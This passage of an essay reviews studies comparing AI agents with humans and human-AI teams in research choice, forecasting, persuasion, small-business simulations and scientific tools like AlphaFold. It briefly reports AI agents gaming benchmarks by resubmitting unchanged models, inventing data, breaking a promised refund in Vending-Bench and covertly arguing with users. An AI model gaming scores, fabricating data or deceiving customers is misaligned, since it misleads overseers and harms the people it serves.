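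Chen and colleagues also tested something close to a human-AI team. In 30 runs, the agents started from an experienced researcher's idea, which they had to try faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the researcher's idea added nothing measurable, although it cost up to $1,200. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

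That is one of the few direct comparisons in research between AI alone and a human-AI team, but the person had a very small role. Nobody looked at the results and redirected the agents, the way Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis. The agents that chose their own direction had also read published work on the problem, so they too had human ideas to draw on.

People made a larger contribution by choosing what to measure. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so someone had to assemble several benchmarks that measured the failure in different ways. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but another AI caught them. A person may therefore be able to let the agents work unsupervised once the goal is well defined, but a badly chosen goal would misdirect 150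 attempts.

An earlier experiment, which Anthropic published in April as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gave an even more lopsided result. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that Claude agents scored 97% against a human baseline of 23%, over 800 hours of research that cost $18,000. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the baseline came from two people who worked for a week. Here too, the agents could measure their progress.

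### Choosing among proposals

In much research, there is no score to improve until someone has chosen a question and spent months on it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI can make such choices in AI safety. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed 60% of the time.

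Even the 60% may be mostly luck. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would typically score about 5 points above or below 50%, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score almost 60% on average. One sign of real skill is that Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. But in Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

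Some of the failure comes from a bias that developers may be able to correct fairly easily. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one.

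The 77% figure also makes the human standard look stronger than it is. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. People therefore had a clear advantage only on pairs where somebody was very sure. Nobody carried out the proposals, so some of the agreement may reflect fashion in the field.

The difference between 60% and 77% could grow when a judge makes several choices in a row. Suppose one of eight proposals is clearly the best, and a judge compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so the best proposal has to win three rounds. If each choice is independent, it wins all three 0.6³ = 22% of the time with the AI as judge and 0.77³ = 46% of the time with a researcher. Choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time.

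But if a trial takes 30 minutes, an agent can try all eight in four hours and keep the winner with hardly any need for judgement. If each trial takes six months, the same search takes four years. This difference in trial length probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a problem on which trials were quick, while Baig and colleagues asked models to choose without trying anything.

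Other tests of research judgement from autumn 2026 had similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. It reports that experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably weaker directions rather than opportunities that people had overlooked.

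Expected success is still an opinion, and *rTaste* (2026) provides better evidence because it covers small experiments that agents proposed and then ran. For the four larger models, about three in five proposals were useful, but there was no sign that an agent's favourite was better than the one it wrote down first. A human-AI team could improve on this if a person could recognise the useful proposals, but the study did not have people make that choice.

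A model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models to choose the next step for a research project and compared the answers with the plans of the project's researchers. The models often disagreed with the researchers in consistent ways, which were partly shared across models, such as preferring to scale up or generalise a result. Nobody knows what the other choice would have led to, so Trehan and Chopra don't treat the researchers' choices as correct.

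### Agents compared with professionals

Office work mixes tasks that a computer can check with tasks that need judgement. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 professionals with AI agents on the same tasks, such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents finished 88% faster and cost over 90% less, but they succeeded much less often and sometimes invented data when they could not read a file. Among the professionals who chose to use AI, those who used it for individual steps worked about 24% faster, while those who handed it the whole process worked about 18% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the result.

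This comes closer to testing human-AI teams than most studies do, but the professionals chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The agents are also a year old. Work done by better agents would need fewer repairs, which could make handing over the whole process the fastest option instead of the slowest.

AI did even worse in early tests on freelance work. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of real freelance projects, as Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. In a 2026 University of California, Berkeley, test covering more than 50 industries, models including ChatGPT-5.5 scored below 25% overall and averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks, according to The College Fix. These models are also out of date, and the two tests used different tasks, so the scores don't show a trend.

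More recent comparisons also show that ability at one kind of checkable work doesn't carry over fully to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's successor came first overall on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but was again weak at software engineering.

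Most of these studies can't show whether a person would have improved the AI's work:

| Study | Work | AI alone? | Team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trials | Programming | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixing measurable AI failures | Yes | Yes, but the person only suggests a first idea |
| Carnegie Mellon and Stanford | Office tasks | Yes | Some professionals chose to use AI |
| Epoch AI | Its employees' own tasks | Yes | No |
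| *TASTE* | Choosing safety proposals | Yes | No |
| Freelance and Berkeley tests | Professional projects | Yes | No |

Only Chen and colleagues deliberately compared AI alone with a team, and they found no difference. Epoch's results are indirect evidence for teams, since an employee who revises a draft that meets 82% of the criteria may finish sooner than one who starts from nothing. But revising someone else's work can take longer than doing it oneself, as it did in the first METR trial and for the slower group of professionals. Epoch did not measure how long revision would take.

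### Whether judgement is the next skill AI will learn

People who expect a short centaur phase can reply that judgement is the next skill AI will acquire. An Anthropic experiment gives this view some support. It compared Claude's choice of a next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes the score as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgement, while gentic.news describes it as how often Claude beat the researcher's choice. The second reading would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean Claude made the better choice in most cases.

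Developers can also train AI directly on human judgement. *TIGER* (2026) describes small models, each trained on one person's ratings of research ideas. For two PhD students, models trained on their own ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas they preferred in 77% and 80% of pairs. A model trained on the other student's ratings was correct in 75% of pairs for each student, while models trained on an AI's ratings were correct in 46% to 67%. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people share some taste that AI doesn't pick up by default and can learn from their ratings. Once AI has learned it, the people who supplied the ratings may no longer be needed for routine choices.

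However, copying a researcher's preferences would not make AI better than the researcher. To become better, it has to learn from how projects turn out, and those results arrive slowly. Developers could use AI graders to supply faster feedback, but a model may then learn to get high ratings rather than do good work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. That would fit its poor results on TASTE, although one model's score on 92 pairs is weak evidence for any explanation.

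The remaining errors may also get harder for people to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and writes that its weaknesses are no longer simple mistakes. A person who used to catch invented facts may not notice that a report emphasises the wrong finding. Human reviewers could then stop being useful before AI has good judgement.

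Scores would show that AI is learning judgement only if they rose over several generations of models on the same questions, and if the tests were large enough to rule out luck. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 50% to 70%. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test with 502 questions, which would narrow that range to roughly 56% to 64%. The test also counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it with the options in both orders, since many models change their answers when the order changes.

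The best average score on Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, an early sign of a trend. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the last criteria may be much harder to meet than the first.

The most convincing evidence would come from projects that are actually carried out. Researchers could let an AI choose some of a laboratory's projects alone and let scientists with the same AI choose others. Reviewers who don't know who chose each project could then judge the results. If the scientists' lead shrank with each new model, judgement would be following the same path as chess. But if the projects took six months, each round would take at least that long, and the AI would be out of date before anyone knew whether its choices were good.

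## Forecasting, persuasion and running a business over long periods

Forecasts are easier to judge than choices between research projects, because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't, while nobody learns what an untried project would have produced. Forecasts are also relevant to Barak and Edelman's doubt about the AI CEO. They argued that extra skill brings little when outcomes are distant, noisy and dependent on other people.

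Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains, or

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

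Randomness in outcomes limits how good a forecaster's score can get. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and skill can reduce only the first term. When the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22. The difference between them would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 such questions. Small gaps between good forecasters are therefore very hard to detect.

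### AI against the best human forecasters

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. In preliminary results, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on questions about data series such as economic statistics.

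However, superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI with superforecasters' past performance instead of having them compete live. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its forecasters have also been too confident. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written while people still led the overall ranking, one of them predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI".

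The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, form one team and the ten best bots form the other. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each season, where a negative number means the Pros won:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
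|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On Metaculus's logarithmic score, a 20-point lead on yes-or-no questions means that the Pros typically put about 22% more probability on what happened. By summer 2026 that lead had shrunk to less than 1%, far too small to distinguish from luck. When Wilson ranked individual people and bots together, Pros still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the separate Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

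So AI has closed most or all of the gap on questions like these. Once accuracy is equal, competition depends on price and speed. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. AI alone has probably already outcompeted such teams on ordinary questions.

### Whether there is anything left to gain

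One would expect two seasons of near-equality whether AI had hit a limit that people had already reached or was passing the human level and still improving.

The market prices that ForecastBench gives its entrants provide some evidence for a ceiling. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters, human and AI, had improved on those prices. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have matched or beaten nearly everyone, and the two leaders may be level on these questions only because both stay close to it.

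But a forecast can be more accurate than the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. The AI's forecasts contained information that the market price did not. Most questions a company faces also have no market price for a CEO to copy.

These tests also have short horizons. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, all had answers by May. None of the tournaments can rule out that AI matches or beats people at three months but adds nothing to a strategy that takes ten years to judge, which could happen if forecasting skill becomes less useful over longer periods.

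A CEO also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the company does one thing rather than another. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters at this. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game that lets researchers reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome changes.

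AI can consider more possibilities than humans can, an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. Ten uncertain yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, and Alexander points out that an AI could forecast all of them for slightly higher fees, while no human team would try. An AI CEO could examine far more plans than a human one, even if it judged each plan no better. A human CEO could order the same forecasts but would then have to act on them.

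### Forecasting with AI help

Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus team contest was designed to test people working with AI. Experiments that do test this show augmentation more clearly than synergy. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people one of two AI assistants. They designed one to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen, yet both made people's forecasts more accurate. Since even the flawed assistant helped, part of the benefit may come from thinking about a question for longer, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

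*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study that included forecasts made by AI alone. Teams of three people forecast the outcomes of live contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. The contracts ended between November 2025 and January 2026, and each person entered a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the people who had AI by how they had used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100.

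| Forecaster | Number of people | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged 13.6, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answers lost about half of its advantage over unaided people.

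Only the nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat it, including the best models, which scored 4.6. These nine were more curious and more willing to doubt themselves, while intelligence tests did not predict who would do well with AI. If the result held up, it would be a striking case of synergy, but Ming formed the groups after the fact, and nine people picked out of 42 may look good for many reasons. Anyone who looked up the market price would also have scored about 3.5. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

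Simple averaging avoids some of these problems because nobody has to decide whom to trust. Suppose the person's typical error is *r* times the AI's, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The average of the two forecasts is more accurate than the AI's when

*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3.

At equal skill (*r* = 1), averaging the two forecasts helps unless the person and the AI always make the same errors. If the person's typical error is 1.5 times the AI's, averaging helps only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. Above about 1.7 times, a plain average is less accurate than the AI's forecast alone, even if their errors are uncorrelated. Giving the person's forecast less weight lets averaging help in more cases, but the possible gain shrinks as the AI's accuracy advantage grows.

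Professional forecasters and bots are now about equally accurate, so this should be close to the best time to combine them. Metaculus compared the two teams in spring but did not score the average of their forecasts, which would be easy to add. The AIA Forecaster result is the best sign that combining them would work, since market consensus still contains a great deal of human judgement.

But the second opinion doesn't have to come from a person. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the group already knows. Groups of different AI models also became more accurate when they deliberated, while groups of copies of one model did not. Diversity alone isn't enough, though, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored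 −12.1 against the Pros, much worse than the ten best.

### Persuasion in one conversation

Persuasion depends on other people more directly than forecasting does, and Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would gain much there. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI.

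AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

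No human-AI team took part. The closest to one was a group of debaters who practised against the AI, studied what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations, and then tried again on their own. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

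That partly supports Barak and Edelman, because the AI showed no sign of arguing more cleverly than a champion when both were limited in how much they could write. But the AI still won, and a human-AI team would have trouble using its method, because a person who read every reply at 240 words a minute before sending it would add more than a minute to each. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show how much that delay alone would hurt the team's performance.

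Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. AI's advantage therefore matters most when people decide immediately, as in a sale or a donation, and much less when an opinion has to last until an election.

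### Persuasion over eight weeks

People in such experiments have agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment closer to everyday use, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

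Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The experiment had no human persuaders or human-AI teams, so it does not show whether AI persuades better than either. These points are also not comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who used a 0-to-100 scale.

The two studies are compatible. AI persuades better than human experts once someone is listening, but it can't make people raise a subject or sit through an argument about it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues from this gap that success in studies does not carry over to the real world, and that the same may be true of other work that is hard to check, such as research. The first claim is too strong, since the donations were real money. A chatbot that has to wait for economic policy to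 come up is also a weak test of what a determined campaign could do.

Barak and Edelman were therefore wrong about persuasion within a conversation, but they may be right about the work that surrounds it. A company or a campaign first has to win people's attention through advertising, reputation or personal contacts, and neither experiment compared people with AI at doing this.

### Picking products that will sell

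Running a business combines forecasting and persuasion with many smaller decisions. Choosing which products to back is one of the most important decisions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answer.

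The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, so it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The human rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Combining the best human with the best AI gave 0.67, so adding the person made the result slightly worse. With only 30 projects, that drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the combination did better than the AI alone.

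Skill made a large difference even though the outcome depended on thousands of backers. This is evidence that other people's choices can be predictable enough for a better forecaster to matter. But the forecasts covered a short period, and the managers had only the information the AI had. An investor would normally meet the founders, and a CEO can change a product that isn't selling.

### Shops run by AI

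A few experiments have let AI run a very small business. In 2025, the company Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for a vending machine. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods. One person who tried the same task for five hours finished with $844.

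The average does not show how badly some runs failed. Some collapsed after the agent got a delivery date wrong, and in one, Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude's worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. The human baseline is also very weak because it was a single attempt by someone with no practice and no AI.

A second version of the simulation covers a full year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an average balance of about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the model had much room to improve even at running a simple business for a year. Some of its profit came from dishonesty, including a refund that it promised a customer and never paid. In a real company, such dishonesty could end up losing money once customers noticed.

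In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office. Over about a month in spring 2025, the shop's worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, and little of it to a second AI acting as CEO.

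A similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom lost more than $1,000 after reporters persuaded it to give away items, including a PlayStation. Persuading others and resisting persuasion are evidently different skills, and a business needs both. All these models are old now, so their losses are weak evidence of what a current agent would earn. They do show that small lapses can make a business fail long before the quality of its strategy matters.

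### What a trial of the two firms would need

None of these experiments matches Barak and Edelman's comparison of an all-AI firm with one led by a person with AI advisors. Project Vend had no human-led shop for comparison, and people stocked its shelves. Vending-Bench compared AI with a person who had no AI. Csaszar and colleagues combined human and AI rankings, but nobody had to carry out a plan and deal with the results.

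A proper trial would give many small firms, such as online shops, the same starting money, AI models and computing budget, and randomly assign a person or an AI to lead each one. The human leaders would need time to learn when to follow their AI advisors, and the leaders' wages would have to count as a cost. Both kinds of firm could hire people to do physical work and sign legal documents, as long as those people made no decisions in the AI-led firms. The final accounts would have to include unpaid refunds, lawsuits and lost customers as well as profit.

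Such a trial would need many firms because luck also affects their results. An AI-led firm that grew 1% faster every month would be almost 13% ahead after a year. If luck typically moved a firm's result by 30 percentage points, the trial would need nearly 90 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting an advantage of 3 points would take nearly 1,600 of each.

It is harder to run a long enough trial than to recruit enough firms. A one-year trial would show which kind of firm is better at pricing, stock and advertising, which Barak and Edelman were willing to leave to AI anyway. Their claim is about strategies that pay off after many years, and by then both kinds of firm would have replaced their AI several times. A game such as Freeciv could simulate a long history in a few days and let researchers replay it hundreds of times, with a person and an AI advisor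 on one side and the same AI alone on the other. But the game's rules never change, so it would leave out much of the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman's argument depends on.

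## Whether narrow systems can speed up science by orders of magnitude

AI could transform science even if people remain better at running companies or choosing research questions. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts protein structures. If enough such narrow systems each made one step of research hundreds or thousands of times faster, science might advance far more quickly without any AI that outcompetes human-AI teams in general.

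Claims about how much AI speeds up science often confuse four quantities:

- the speed of one step, such as finding a protein's shape
- the number of outputs, such as structures, forecasts or papers
- the speed of a whole field, from a new question to a result that people can use
- the value of the discoveries

Narrow systems have improved the first two by factors of ten to more than a thousand, but there is much less evidence of large gains in the other two. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, describing AlphaFold's work as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure is the time students would have needed to solve 200 million structures, at five years each. Most of these proteins interest very few researchers, so nobody would have paid students to solve them all, and AlphaFold did not produce a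 billion years' worth of discoveries.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs bind to it. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). Reading the chain from DNA is cheap, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. In the field's regular blind test, a prediction that scores 90 is considered as good as an experimental result. Until 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold averaged almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged almost 90 in 2020.

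The number of available structures then grew enormously. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, held 260,724 entries on 1 October 2026 (RCSB PDB, *Newsletter*, 2026). Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions, about 1,000 for every experimental entry. The archive often holds several entries for one protein, and Hill and Stein put the number of unique experimental structures at around 130,000, which would make the ratio about 2,000 to 1.

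The gain was much smaller for human proteins. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, the share of their amino acids with a known or predicted structure rose from 48% to 76%, a factor of 1.6. The number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29, which may matter more to researchers who study those proteins.

Predictions are also less reliable than experiments. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high, 10% of amino acids were more than 2 ångströms from their measured position, which is longer than a typical chemical bond. The median error at that confidence was 0.6 ångströms, twice the difference between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins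 had very high confidence scores, though many of the others probably belong to regions with no fixed shape.

Hill and Stein found that scientists kept publishing experimental protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures submitted near the end of the study, in early 2024, used data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. They may still do experiments because AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know its shape when a drug or another protein is attached. Another reason may be that scientists prefer to continue the work they trained for.

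AlphaFold had a clearer effect on other research about proteins. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which a prediction added little, with proteins that had none. After AlphaFold's release, the number of papers grew 16 to 25% more for proteins without a structure than for those with one, and by 2024 the difference had reached 35 to 40%. This is a large effect for one tool, but some of it may come from researchers switching proteins. The comparison also doesn't measure how much faster biology as a whole advanced.

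A single prediction can sometimes be very valuable. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs and shown that fertilisation depends on it, but did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer. The team still had to test this with experiments, which supported it. The value of such a discovery is hard to judge from a count of structures or papers.

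### Weather forecasts and new materials

Traditional weather models solve physical equations for the atmosphere, while AI models learn from records of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs both. When its first AI model entered daily use in February 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over the best physical models on some measures. A later version produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF says this version runs more than 10 times as fast as the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

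The forecasts themselves have improved far less. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the AI model's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than the physical model's for most variables. That improvement is valuable, but far short of a thousandfold gain. The AI model also still needs a physical model to turn observations into the estimate of the current atmosphere from which its forecast starts.

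Average errors can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physical model still beat leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The sample included about 160,000 heat records in 2020 alone, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. The AI models came from Google DeepMind, Huawei and a team in Shanghai, so the result may not hold for ECMWF's own AI models.

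AI has predicted new materials much faster than laboratories can confirm them. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were likely to be stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, about one for every 500 stable candidates. A stable crystal also may not be useful, for instance as a battery material.

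A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tries to make such materials automatically. According to King, it combines computer predictions, knowledge from published papers, robots and automated analysis. Its builders reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that about two thirds of its apparent successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. If they are right, the robots made samples quickly, but the automated analysis could not reliably identify them.

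### How much a fast step speeds up the whole

Suppose a project takes one year and AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast. That share now takes *p*/*k* of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

This is Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up of the whole project for different values of *p* and *k*.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*p*) | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instant |
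|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once AI has made one step of a research project 1,000 times as fast, speeding up that step further hardly shortens the project, because the other steps take as long as before. To make the whole project 100 times as fast, AI must speed up at least 99% of the original work. For the same reason, Anthropic's research sped up much less than its coding.

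Drug development has a low *p* for most AI tools. Researchers first establish that a protein plays a part in a disease, then look for a molecule that binds to it, test that molecule in animals and run trials in people. The process typically takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose it takes 12, with one year to find the protein's structure, four for the other laboratory and animal work, and seven for human trials and approval. Finding the structure instantly would make the whole process only 1.09 times as fast. If AI did all five years of work before the trials 1,000 times as fast, the whole process would be 1.7 times as fast.

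Regulatory changes can achieve more than that. In 1989, researchers published the structure of an enzyme that HIV needs, and saquinavir, the first drug to block it, won approval in 1995. According to Hill and Stein, its development took six years, about half the usual time, because regulators had introduced faster reviews during the AIDS epidemic.

AI could also shorten trials by finding better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients and can recruit them sooner. But if the trial has to show how patients are doing after three years, it still has to follow them for that long.

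Better drug candidates could increase the number of new drugs without speeding up the development of any of them. If one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved, and AI raises this to five in ten, the same trials produce five times as many drugs. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this gain, because it measures only how long the work takes. Even perfect selection would increase the output of those trials at most tenfold.

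So far, AlphaFold has not visibly increased even early-stage drug research. Hill and Stein found no rise in published tests of whether molecules bind to the newly predicted proteins, though their estimate is imprecise and companies keep many such tests secret. The reason is more likely to be that researchers don't yet know what many of these proteins do, or whether they cause disease, than that possible targets are scarce. By one estimate, up to 4,500 human proteins could respond to drugs, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of these. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, the basic research that AlphaFold has encouraged could lead to more drugs later.

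When computing takes up most of a project's time, the gains can be much larger. Suppose a climate scientist spends one hour setting up a project and 99 hours waiting for simulations. An AI that runs the simulations 1,000 times as fast cuts the project from 100 hours to about 66 minutes, a 91-fold speed-up. Mathematics can come close to this, because a computer can both search for a proof and check it.

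### When a fast step replaces slow ones

In these examples, *p* stays the same after AI arrives. But a fast step can make slow ones unnecessary, which raises *p*. If AI speeds up half of a project 1,000 times and makes another 30% of the work unnecessary, only 20% remains at the old speed. The project then goes about five times as fast, instead of about twice as fast.

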